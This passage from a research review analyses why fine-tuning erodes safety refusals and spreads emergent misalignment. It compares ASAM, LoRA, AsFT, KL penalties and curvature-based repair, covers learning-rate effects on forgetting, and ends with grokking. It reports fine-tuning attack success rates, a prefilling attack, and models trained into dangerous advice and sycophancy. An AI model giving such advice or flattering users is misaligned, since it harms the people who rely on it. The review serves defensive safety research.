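If sharp directions make refusals fragile, methods that avoid them should help. Guo and colleagues compared ordinary full fine-tuning with ASAM and with LoRA. These are the results for the models first trained on about 10,000 refusals, averaged over two random seeds (all in per cent):

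| Model and method | ASR, 100 examples | ASR, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, ordinary | 67.5 | 57.6 | 68.7 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5, ASAM | 24.5 | 34.2 | 72.6 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5, LoRA | 2.5 | 16.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1, ordinary | 59.6 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| Llama-3.1, ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1, LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |

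ASAM helps in all four comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning, and LoRA helps much more. ASAM is less reliable for models without the extra safety training. On the standard Qwen model, it lowers ASR from 63.6 to 32.7 per cent after 100 examples, but after 5,000 ASR is slightly higher with ASAM (60.3 per cent) than with ordinary fine-tuning (57.9 per cent). On the standard Llama model, ASAM lowers ASR only from 75.4 to 63.3 per cent even after 100 examples.

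The methods also used different settings. All runs lasted five epochs, but the learning rates and batch sizes were as follows:

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Approximate steps on 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 | 25 |
| ASAM | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 50 |
| LoRA | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 32 | 16 to 20 |

ASAM took twice as many steps as ordinary fine-tuning, with smaller batches. According to Kim and colleagues' results, both differences should have made safety worse, so the comparison probably understates ASAM's benefit. LoRA had the largest batches and the fewest steps, which may have helped it. Its learning rate is not comparable with those of the other methods.

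The ordinary runs used what Kim and colleagues would call poor settings, including a learning rate at which their own models permanently lost their refusals. Llama also lost much of its general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 47.2 per cent after only 100 examples and to 27.6 per cent after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Guo and colleagues describe the early loss of general ability as mild, which is fair for Qwen but not for Llama. Some of what ASAM and LoRA prevented may therefore be general damage from steps that were too large. A sweep of learning rates for each method would show how much of the advantage of ASAM and LoRA remains when ordinary fine-tuning also has good settings.

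### Whether the geometry changes or survives

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, report that fine-tuning preserves the geometry of the loss for harmful content, which seems to contradict Guo and colleagues. They compute the model's loss on each example in a dataset before and after fine-tuning, then correlate the two sets of losses. Across three models, the correlation is 0.85 to 0.99 for harmful examples but at most 0.55 for Dolly, the dataset used for fine-tuning. They also compare the curvature of the loss on a grid of small weight changes around a Llama-3 model. The pattern of curvature differs by 1.46 per cent for harmful content and 20.37 per cent for general instructions.

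These results are compatible with an 11-fold sharpening in one matrix, because the two teams measured different things. A correlation ignores any change that affects all examples equally. If fine-tuning lowered the loss on every harmful text by the same amount, the correlation would be 1, even though the model had become more likely to produce such texts. Bach and colleagues' grid also combines changes across many layers, so it could miss a local change in the last layer. The grid's figures also seem rather unstable. With LoRA, the difference for harmful content is 12.79 per cent, although the correlations suggest that LoRA preserves the losses better than full fine-tuning.

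Both teams conclude that fine-tuning leaves much of what safety training taught in place. Bach and colleagues use this to repair models. Their basic update is

Δθ = H⁻¹∇L_harm

where L_harm is the loss on harmful text and H is the Hessian of the loss on the task the model should keep. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the update in directions where the task loss is steep and enlarges it where the task loss is flat. The update can then make harmful text less likely at little cost to the task.

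In Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly raised the rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 1.4 to 25.5 per cent. The repair lowered it to 3.0 per cent, while the task loss rose only from 1.2 to 1.3. A simpler method that didn't use curvature raised the loss on harmful text more than the repair did, but left the rate of harmful answers at 22.0 per cent. This is good evidence that curvature is useful for choosing a repair, but weaker evidence about why the refusals disappeared. The repaired model was also still easy to attack. When given the first four tokens of a compliant answer, it continued harmfully 63.0 per cent of the time, compared with 47.4 per cent for the original model.

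### Which directions are dangerous

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that the safety basin is narrow in some directions and wide in others. They subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the chat model to get an "alignment direction". Llama-2 stayed safe when they moved it a long way in this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved it in the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes. Their method, AsFT, therefore penalizes the part of each update that is perpendicular to the alignment direction:

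total loss = task loss + λ‖perpendicular part of the update‖²

They tested AsFT with LoRA on 1,000 examples, of which up to 20 per cent were harmful. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, the share of unsafe answers fell from 21.5 per cent with ordinary LoRA fine-tuning to 4.1 per cent with AsFT, with no loss of accuracy on the task. On entirely clean data it fell only from 2.4 to 1.6 per cent, because ordinary fine-tuning had done little damage. The results therefore support AsFT mainly as a defence against harmful data.

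Yang and colleagues' evidence that perpendicular directions are especially dangerous is less convincing. Harmful updates were almost exactly perpendicular to the alignment direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, but so were random directions, at about 0.0085. With this many dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The penalty therefore probably falls on most of the update, and AsFT may work largely by keeping the model close to where it started. Comparing it with an equally strong penalty on the whole update would test this. Kim and colleagues tried an L2 penalty on Dolly, and ASR fell only from 15.96 to 14.42 per cent, but a single result with one penalty strength isn't conclusive.

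Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of how benign training reaches the dangerous directions. They assume that safety depends on a small number of sharp directions and that the fine-tuning gradient g initially points away from all of them. In a model with billions of weights, this is what one would expect of an unrelated task. But the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a time t with very small steps, the weights have moved by

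−tg + ½t²(∇g)g + smaller terms

where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. The first term does no harm, because g has no part in the sensitive directions. The second term can have such a part, since curvature bends the path. Movement in the sensitive directions then grows with t², and because the loss of safety grows with the square of that movement, it grows with t⁴. Training for twice as long multiplies the early damage by 16. If the gradient had pointed in a sensitive direction from the start, the damage would only quadruple.

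This could explain why refusals seem to change little at first and then collapse suddenly. The theory also predicts that cutting the learning rate to a quarter and taking four times as many steps makes no difference, because t corresponds to the sum of the learning rates. Kim and colleagues found smaller learning rates safer even with extra epochs, but they did not keep that sum fixed. If their result holds with the sum fixed, the theory leaves something out, perhaps the noise in each batch.

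Springer and colleagues' experiments test only part of the theory. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and confirmed that curvature for safe answers is concentrated in a few directions. They also computed an overlap score, which is high when the weights have moved in those directions. The score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones under full fine-tuning, but did not clearly separate them under LoRA. They did not measure how the damage grows over time, so the fourth-power law remains untested. They calculated the score from the finished model's weights, so a developer would have to complete a run before using it.

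They describe the loss of safety as structurally inevitable, but this is true only if their assumptions hold. In their own results, Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either benign dataset (dialogue summaries or school mathematics).

Most of these accounts are compatible once we consider the direction in which the weights move. A random change moves the weights very little along any small set of sharp directions, so a model can tolerate a lot of noise, as Peng and colleagues found, and still lose its refusals after a short movement along a sharp direction. The accounts still differ on when the sharpness arises. Springer and colleagues' theory requires the original model to have sharp safety directions, whereas Guo and colleagues find that the model starts out rather flat and becomes sharp in its last layers during fine-tuning.

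### Whether sharpness causes the loss of safety

Training with ASAM comes closest to an experimental test of this view, because ASAM is designed to reduce sharpness. Guo and colleagues say that ASAM and LoRA protect refusals by suppressing sharpness in the last layers, but they report no sharpness measurements for either method. ASAM flattens the loss on Alpaca, which doesn't necessarily flatten the loss on refusals. LoRA has no term that rewards flatness, yet it protected refusals far better than ASAM did. This suggests that, at least in these runs, restricting how the weights can move matters more than seeking flat regions.

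Guo and colleagues measured the sharpness for refusals only before and after fine-tuning. Measuring it every few steps would help to show whether it rises before refusals decline. If it rose while the model still refused nearly everything, it could be a cause of the decline and a useful warning sign. If it rose only as refusals became less likely, it would probably be another measure of the decline. The test should also use a Fisher matrix based on the model's own answers, because with fixed refusal texts, part of the link between sharpness and refusals comes from how sharpness is measured.

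A stronger test would change sharpness directly. Researchers could add a penalty on the refusal curvature in the last layers and compare the result with an ordinary run that reaches the same training loss and moves the weights equally far. If the penalized model kept more of its refusals, that would show sharpness has an effect of its own. Without such controls, simpler explanations remain possible. For example, ASAM may have protected refusals the same way early stopping does, by leaving the model with a higher loss on Alpaca.

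## Whether runs with equal training loss can generalize differently

Suppose two runs on the same data reach the same training loss, one in a few large steps and the other in many small ones. If only the loss matters, the two models should also behave alike outside the training data. Kim and colleagues' account predicts that the large steps do more damage, because they push the weights further from where they started. If extra training is harmful in itself, as one reading of Schreiber and Goldstein's view implies, the run with small steps should do more damage because it lasts longer. If the shape of the loss surface matters, the runs can end at different points with the same loss, and large steps should do the most damage where the surface is sharp.

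### Earlier evidence from seeds and initial learning rates

Models can fit the same data equally well and still generalize differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which set the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent. But on pairs with the subject and object swapped ("the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent.

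Schreiber and Goldstein's runs showed that emergent misalignment also varies with the seed, so the loss view can hold, at best, only for averages over seeds. Researchers who do one run per learning rate may also mistake a difference between seeds for an effect of the learning rate.

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, studied networks trained from scratch. Networks trained with a large learning rate that was later lowered generalized better than networks trained with a small rate throughout, although both fitted the training data. They attribute this to the learning rate changing the order in which a network learns different patterns. With a small rate, a network first memorizes patterns that are hard to fit but easy to generalize. It then generalizes worse than a network that started with a large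 rate on patterns that are easier to fit but hard to generalize. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2023) found that language models with the same pretraining loss can perform differently on other tasks, and that models do better when the loss around them is flatter.

In recent fine-tuning experiments, however, small learning rates have mostly worked better. The two findings may be compatible, because a network trained from scratch has no earlier abilities to lose.

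### Learning rates compared at equal loss

Rofin and colleagues ran the most direct test. They fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models (OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3) on the preferred responses in Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. They used AdamW with a batch size of 256 and no weight decay, and ended each run when its validation loss stopped improving or it reached 30,000 steps. At checkpoints, they measured average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science knowledge and common sense.

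Every run lost some of the original model's ability. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more. The paper shows the learning rates and the size of the gaps only in graphs, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

The results were similar on a second dataset, Tülu 3, but the curves were almost flat. The models lost ability quickly at the start, then held steady through most of the fall in training loss. This is further evidence against the loss view, at least for general abilities.

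Rofin and colleagues argue that larger weight updates can't trivially explain the gap, because all the runs reach the same loss. But equal loss doesn't rule this out, because two models with the same loss can be at very different distances from the original model. Rofin and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved, so Kim and colleagues' explanation in terms of distance remains possible.

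### Why larger steps might cause more forgetting

The explanation that Rofin and colleagues prefer concerns the model's internal features. For a given layer, they find the k directions in which the activations vary most, before and after fine-tuning, and compute the average angle between the two sets:

mean principal angle = (1/k) Σᵢ arccos σᵢ(Q_base Q_tunedᵀ)

The rows of each Q are the k directions, and σᵢ is the i-th singular value of the product. The angle is zero if the two sets span the same space and grows as the features become less similar. At any given training loss, the angle was larger for higher learning rates.

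To see why, they examined the first 100 steps of training. They moved the weights only part of the way along each step and measured how the loss and the angle changed. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell less with each further bit of movement. For example, a full step might lower the loss by 0.010 and turn the features by one unit, while half a step lowers the loss by 0.0075 and turns them by half a unit. Smaller steps therefore turn the features less for the same reduction in loss. In this example, the half step turns them by only 0.67 units per 0.010 of loss.

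Most of the difference in drift appeared early, when the losses at different learning rates were still similar. The learning rate may therefore matter more at the start of a run than later.

The same effect appeared in a toy model with 100 features. The model started with one set of useful features and had to learn a second set that partly overlapped with the first. There were fewer training examples than features, so many solutions fitted the data perfectly. Runs with small steps and runs with large steps both reached nearly zero loss, but the large steps erased more of the old features that the new task did not need.

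Rofin and colleagues also connect forgetting to sharpness. Fine-tuning a sharper pretrained checkpoint at a fixed learning rate had much the same effect as raising the learning rate. In SmolLM3-3B, sharpness and later forgetting both rose suddenly at the stage of pretraining when the developers lowered the learning rate. The researchers tried to reproduce the rise in sharpness by continuing pretraining for 2,000 steps, either at a constant rate or with decay over the second half, but sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the run was too short or that the change of data interfered. The evidence that lowering the pretraining rate increases sharpness, and so later forgetting, is therefore mostly correlational.

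### A study in which large steps did no harm

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, found no advantage for small learning rates. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the first 1,024 tokens of its answers to questions from a reasoning dataset, with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. They then picked checkpoints with similar accuracy on AIME-24, a mathematics competition, and compared them on two broader tests (all scores in per cent):

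| Learning rate | Step | AIME-24 (matched) | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 5.2 | 26.5 | 17.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 26.3 | 55.0 | 27.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 25.0 | 49.3 | 26.6 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 | 25.2 | 47.8 | 26.6 |

Of the learning rates compared, the highest gave the best result on both tests. The run that used it also had twice the total learning rate, summed over training steps, of the run with the lowest rate, so it had more opportunity to move the weights. The comparison omits 2 × 10⁻⁴, which badly damaged the model.

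This result conflicts less with Rofin and colleagues' than it seems to. At every learning rate, scores roughly doubled on MMLU-Pro and rose by 50 to 60 per cent on GPQA, so the experiment mostly measured how well new skills carried over, with little sign of forgetting that a small rate could have prevented. Training on the student's own answers may also require smaller changes than training on text from another source. The researchers also matched the runs on accuracy, so the training losses may have differed.

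The amount of each answer they trained on had a much larger effect than the learning rate. They trained a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on either whole answers or only the first 512 tokens. On MATH500, a mathematics test, the whole-answer version scored 43.4 per cent and the 512-token version 47.6. On MMLU-Pro, the whole-answer version scored 30.7 per cent and the 512-token version 1.0, compared with 9.1 before training. The 512-token version trained for more steps (60 against 10), but the pair is still a clear example of models with similar mathematical skill behaving very differently elsewhere.

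### Small fixed rates and loss-adaptive rates

A small learning rate is useful only if the model still learns the new task. Prashant and colleagues compared a small fixed rate with FINCH, their loss-adaptive schedule, and with several other methods. These are some of their results for learning facts about invented authors:

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new task (%) | Qwen3-4B, change on old tasks | Llama-3-8B, new task (%) | Llama-3-8B, change on old tasks |
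|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small fixed rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Gradient clipping at 0.01 | 81.8 | −8.3 | 82.5 | −8.5 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

Five of the six methods reach 82 to 84 per cent on the new task, but the average change on the old tasks ranges from −9.6 to +0.1, so performance on the new task doesn't determine how much a model forgets.

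The small fixed rate has low accuracy partly because of how Prashant and colleagues chose it. They took the largest rate that kept forgetting below 2 points on validation data, which ruled out any rate that learned more but forgot slightly more. They also trained for at most five epochs, or about 1,100 steps at the smaller of their two batch sizes. Rofin and colleagues allowed up to 30,000 steps, though on a different dataset. A small fixed rate might have learned many more of the facts in a longer run, perhaps with more forgetting.

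FINCH's success is consistent with Rofin and colleagues' finding that features drift most at the start, when FINCH keeps the learning rate low. The standard runs warmed up over only the first 5 per cent of training. Comparing FINCH with a much longer warm-up would show whether adapting the rate to the loss adds anything.

### Bad behaviour inside and outside the training topic

The experiments so far concern general abilities. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent for the spread of bad behaviour. They trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on dangerous advice about medicine or extreme sports, then measured how often they gave dangerous advice on the training topic (in-domain) and on others such as cooking and DIY (out-of-domain). They repeated this for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

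The two rates fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in and p_out are the in-domain and out-of-domain rates. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 98 per cent about 2. The slope β describes how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For medical training and DIY questions, one line fitted all five models with an R² of 0.97.

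Changing the learning rate, weight decay or number of epochs mostly moved models along the line. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope differed by at most 0.13 across weight-decay settings, and by no more than that between LoRA and full-parameter training. A lower learning rate therefore made a model less dangerous on other topics mainly because it had learned less of the dangerous behaviour. This agrees with the loss view and with the small differences between Zhang and colleagues' 29 schedules at equal loss.

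The fit is not exact enough to rule out modest effects of the learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues tried learning rates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², so some runs learned almost nothing, and such a wide range makes a high R² easier to reach. Even with an R² of 0.97, the typical distance from the line is 17 per cent of the overall spread. If that spread is one probit unit, the distance is about 7 percentage points when the measured rate is near 50 per cent. They also list only one random seed.

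A line fitted to four models predicts a fifth less reliably. In this test, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for dangerous advice. OLMo-3-7B was one exception, with a slope of 0.16 when trained on extreme sports and tested on medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

### Training only some of the layers

The choice of layers changed the slope much more. Mukherjee and colleagues trained three consecutive layers at a time and froze the rest. When the model was trained on medical data and asked DIY questions, the slope was 0.63 for the first three layers and 0.37 for the last three. For dangerous advice, the slope was shallower with the last three layers than with the first three in all ten pairs of topics. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, training the last three layers also gave a shallower slope than training the full model in every pair, by a median of 0.28.

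A shallower slope reduces the spread only once the model has learned the behaviour well. Suppose both lines have an intercept of −0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The out-of-domain rates are then:

| In-domain rate | First layers (slope 0.63) | Last layers (slope 0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 62% | 49% |

At an in-domain rate of 10 per cent, training the last layers would spread the behaviour more rather than less, so Mukherjee and colleagues claim a benefit only for well-learned behaviour.

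They do not know why depth matters. Early layers may hold features that affect behaviour on many topics. To test this, they added an "unsafe" direction to the activations of one layer at a time, without changing any weights. The model gave the most dangerous advice when they added it to a middle layer, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. Sycophancy spread to other topics almost completely whichever layers they trained.

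### Changing the objective or the data

Developers can also change what the training rewards. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested several such changes on two Qwen2.5 models. One adds a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × KL divergence from the original model

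One method penalizes the KL divergence, computed on the fine-tuning data, with λ set to 0.1. Another, LDIFS, penalizes changes in the activations instead. A third adds 5 per cent more training examples, all ordinary good answers. It selects answers that are much less probable under deliberately misaligned models than under an aligned model, and leaves out refusals.

For the 7-billion-parameter model, these are the average shares of misaligned answers after training on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice:

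| Method | General questions (%) | Questions on the training topic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 |
| Activation penalty (LDIFS) | 18.8 | 36.0 |
| Selected good examples | 1.0 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty nearly eliminates broad misalignment, but it also prevents much of the narrow learning. The averages understate this loss of narrow learning because answers too incoherent to judge don't count as misaligned. After medical training without the penalty, 32 per cent of answers to medical questions were incoherent, compared with 4 per cent with it. Among coherent answers, the penalty cut misalignment from 76 to 37 per cent on medical questions and from 22 to 1.6 per cent on general ones.

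Mukherjee and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of how much of this comes from learning less. With a slope of 0.8, close to some of their full-model results, the fall on medical questions alone would lower the general rate from 22 to about 6 per cent. The observed rate was 1.6 per cent, so the penalty probably does more than slow learning. The comparison is approximate because Mukherjee and colleagues did not fit a line for these general questions, and each of Kaczér and colleagues' results comes from a single run. A run with no penalty, stopped at the same in-domain rate, would be a better control.

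The KL penalty also makes it harder for a model to learn harmless tasks that differ greatly from what it already does. With ordinary training, a model learned to simplify algebra in which the operators had swapped meanings, and scored 30 per cent at the first level of difficulty, but with the penalty it scored zero. It still learned to answer questions in Faroese, slightly better than without the penalty. The protection is also easily lost. Kaczér and colleagues cite *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* for the finding that a little further training without the penalty makes the misalignment spread again.

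With the selected good examples, the model learned the narrow behaviour fully and the broad misalignment almost disappeared, which separates the two outcomes more clearly. The effect was weaker but still large in the 32-billion-parameter model. After medical training, misalignment fell from 35.4 to 7.9 per cent on general questions, but only from 64.3 to 59.2 per cent on medical questions. Some misalignment may remain hidden, as it did in the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data.

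These findings are consistent with the loss view, which applies only to runs with the same data and objective. They suggest that a developer who needs a model to learn only one narrow behaviour will have more success changing the data, the objective or the trained layers than adjusting the learning rate.

### Whether forgetting and spreading misalignment follow the same rule

On present evidence, runs with equal training loss probably don't generalize differently, although a higher learning rate made models forget more of their general abilities at equal loss. The better a model had learned dangerous advice, the more that advice spread, with little sign that the learning rate had a separate effect.

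A plausible reason is that forgetting is a side effect of training, while the spread of bad behaviour is part of what the model learns. The fine-tuning data doesn't reward a model for forgetting science, so forgetting depends on how much the steps disturb features that the new task doesn't use. Dangerous medical advice and dangerous DIY advice probably share features, so each step towards one is also a step towards the other, whatever its size. This explanation fits Luo and colleagues' finding that the loss of internal representations, unlike the change in behaviour, depended on the sum of the squared learning rates, which gives large steps extra weight.

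The activation penalty, LDIFS, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. If feature drift caused misalignment to spread, penalizing drift should have reduced the spread. LDIFS had no effect, but changing its strength also made almost no difference, so it may have been too weak to restrain the features.

Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment is the hardest result to reconcile with this explanation, because a much lower learning rate removed most of the misalignment but almost none of the coding skill. The run with the lower rate may still have learned much less than its skill score suggests, but we can't tell without its training loss.

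If the explanation is right, small steps should protect refusals during benign fine-tuning even at equal loss, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, because refusing is an old ability that the new data don't cover. But when the data teach harmful behaviour, small steps should help mainly because the model learns less of it.

None of these studies measured both forgetting and misalignment in the same runs. A direct test would be to train one model on bad medical advice at several learning rates, with several seeds each, and plot general ability and misalignment against training loss. If learning rate affects forgetting but not misalignment at equal training loss, the ability curves should differ between learning rates and the misalignment curves should overlap.

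## Whether longer training turns a shallow behaviour into a general one

Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest stopping soon after a model has learned its task, but a well-known finding about small networks, called grokking, suggests that longer training can help. Some of these networks memorize their training examples early, fail on new examples for a long time, and then start to get them right. If the same thing happens in safety training, a developer who stops when the loss levels off may stop while the behaviour is still shallow.

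### The modular-arithmetic experiments

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer with about 400,000 weights on tables of arithmetic. One table was for division modulo 97, where a/b is the number that, when multiplied by b, leaves the same remainder as a after division by 97. For example, 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. They gave the network each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about size or order. They trained it on half of the table and tested it on the other half.

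Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. At the team's usual batch size of 512, a million steps is about 110,000 passes through the training data.

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table is in the training set. For one operation, when that share was about 25 to 30 per cent, removing 1 per cent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose nearly together. Networks generalized only when the learning rate was within a roughly tenfold range. Of the changes tested, weight decay helped most, cutting the data needed to less than half of what most of the others required.

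### Why weight decay favours the general solution

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers an explanation based on competition between two parts of the network:

1. A memorizing circuit stores each training answer separately, while a general circuit computes the answers. Both fit the training data, but the network learns the memorizing circuit faster.
2. Once every training answer is correct, the network can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which takes larger weights. Weight decay pushes against this by shrinking the weights at every step.
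3. Training then favours the circuit that produces more confidence for a given size of weights. Memorizing needs more weight for every extra example, but the general circuit needs the same amount however many there are.
4. The general circuit slowly grows and the memorizing circuit shrinks. Test accuracy rises when the general circuit begins to dominate.

For example, suppose memorizing needs one unit of weight per example and the general circuit needs 50 units in total. Memorizing then takes less weight than the general circuit for 30 examples, but far more for 4,000. The account therefore predicts that longer training doesn't help below a critical dataset size, and experiments confirmed this. They also showed that a network that already generalizes can lose the ability after further training on too small a dataset, which is called "ungrokking".

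*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) describes grokking, or delayed generalization, in terms of the overall size of a network's weights. Training loss is low at any size above some minimum, but test loss is low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data quickly but generalize only after its weights shrink into that range. Liu et al. used this idea to produce grokking on image, language and molecule tasks, and to remove it from arithmetic tasks.

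Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, varied the weight decay of a four-layer feed-forward network learning addition modulo 97. The delay here is the number of steps between 99 per cent training accuracy and 99 per cent test accuracy:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Mean delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
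| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data |

In the four rows with a delay, the delay times the weight decay is between 19 and 25, so the delay is roughly inversely proportional to the weight decay. Doubling the best weight decay stopped the network from learning even its training examples. In a transformer, the delays were much noisier and did not fall steadily as weight decay rose.

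Manir and Rupa also recorded the typical size of a weight when each network generalized. In five networks of the same width, it was between 0.016 and 0.025, although the delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. This supports the idea that weights must shrink to a certain size before a network generalizes, but each network was trained only once, and the largest value is 1.6 times the smallest.

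Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because the million-step run by Power and colleagues used none. It seems to speed up grokking without being necessary for it.

A model that generalizes late in training can lose that ability if training continues. In *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, Verma (2026) found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0 cut the time to generalize from 1,090 epochs to 83. When 20 runs continued to 20,000 epochs, 16 kept their accuracy on new examples and four lost it. Which runs lost accuracy depended on the random seed and had no clear relation to weight decay.

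### A proof for ridge regression

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has more weights (m) than training examples (n), and starts from random weights with variance ν². It learns by gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ. The proof establishes three stages:

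1. The training error soon becomes small.
2. The error on new examples stays large for long afterwards.
3. The error on new examples eventually becomes small as well.

The delay arises because the training examples affect only some directions in weight space. With 1,000 weights and 100 examples, the gradient of the training error always lies in the 100 dimensions that the examples span. In the other 900, only weight decay changes the weights, multiplying their random starting values by (1 − ηλ) at each step. What remains of these values doesn't affect predictions on the training examples but adds errors on new ones.

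For random Gaussian inputs, Xu and colleagues give limits on both times. Let ε be the error that counts as small, and let μ be the smallest positive eigenvalue of the matrix ΦᵀΦ, where Φ holds the training inputs. The training error is below ε after at most t₁ steps, and the error on new examples stays above ε until at least t₂:

t₁ ≤ n ln(14mν²/ε) / (2ημ)

t₂ ≥ ln((m − n)ν²/(8mε)) / (2.02ηλ)

Their default settings are n = 100, m = 1,000, ν² = 1, η = 1 and ε = 0.01. Random-matrix theory gives μ of about 0.47 in this case. The formulas then give:

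| Weight decay | Training error small by step | Error on new examples large until at least step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 1,500 | 120,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,500 | 1,200 |

Cutting weight decay tenfold makes the second limit ten times longer and leaves the first unchanged. At a weight decay of 0.001, the formulas no longer guarantee any delay. Larger starting weights lengthen the delay, but only logarithmically. A higher learning rate shortens both limits in the same proportion, so generalization happens sooner but the order of events stays the same. In experiments with two-layer neural networks, these settings affected the delay in similar ways.

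In this kind of grokking, the model has less to discover than in the arithmetic kind. The true answers in the worked example are so small that always predicting zero would give an average squared error of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The late improvement therefore comes from losing random noise and doesn't require the model to find a rule.

In fine-tuning, weight decay towards zero would probably do harm, because it would shrink the directions that the fine-tuning data leave alone, which hold most of what the model learned before, including its other abilities. LoRA avoids this problem because its weight decay pulls the model towards its pretrained state instead. Power and colleagues found that decay towards a network's starting weights also helped it generalize, though slightly less than decay towards zero.

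Weight decay is also far too weak in ordinary fine-tuning to act in this way, so it is unlikely to be the reason if longer fine-tuning makes a behaviour more general. With Power and colleagues' usual settings (a learning rate of 10⁻³ and a weight decay of 1), decay alone would halve a weight in about 700 steps, but with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01, it would take about 7 million steps.

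### Delayed generalization in language models

Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, looked for delayed generalization in the first 2,000 steps of pretraining. They trained models with 35 to 130 million parameters on web text, then tested whether the models preferred grammatical sentences ("Raymond is selling this sketch") to ungrammatical ones ("Raymond is selling this sketches"). They divided the test pairs by whether the key phrase (here "this sketch" or "this sketches") appeared word for word in the training text.

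In five of the six kinds of grammar tested, the models reached 80 per cent accuracy on phrases in the training text 100 to 900 steps before they reached it on other phrases. Randomly dividing the phrases into groups of the same sizes rarely produced such long lags. However, phrases that appear in web text probably also contain more common words, which models early in training handle better, and the random divisions don't control for this. The lag was also far shorter than in arithmetic, and the training loss was still falling throughout.

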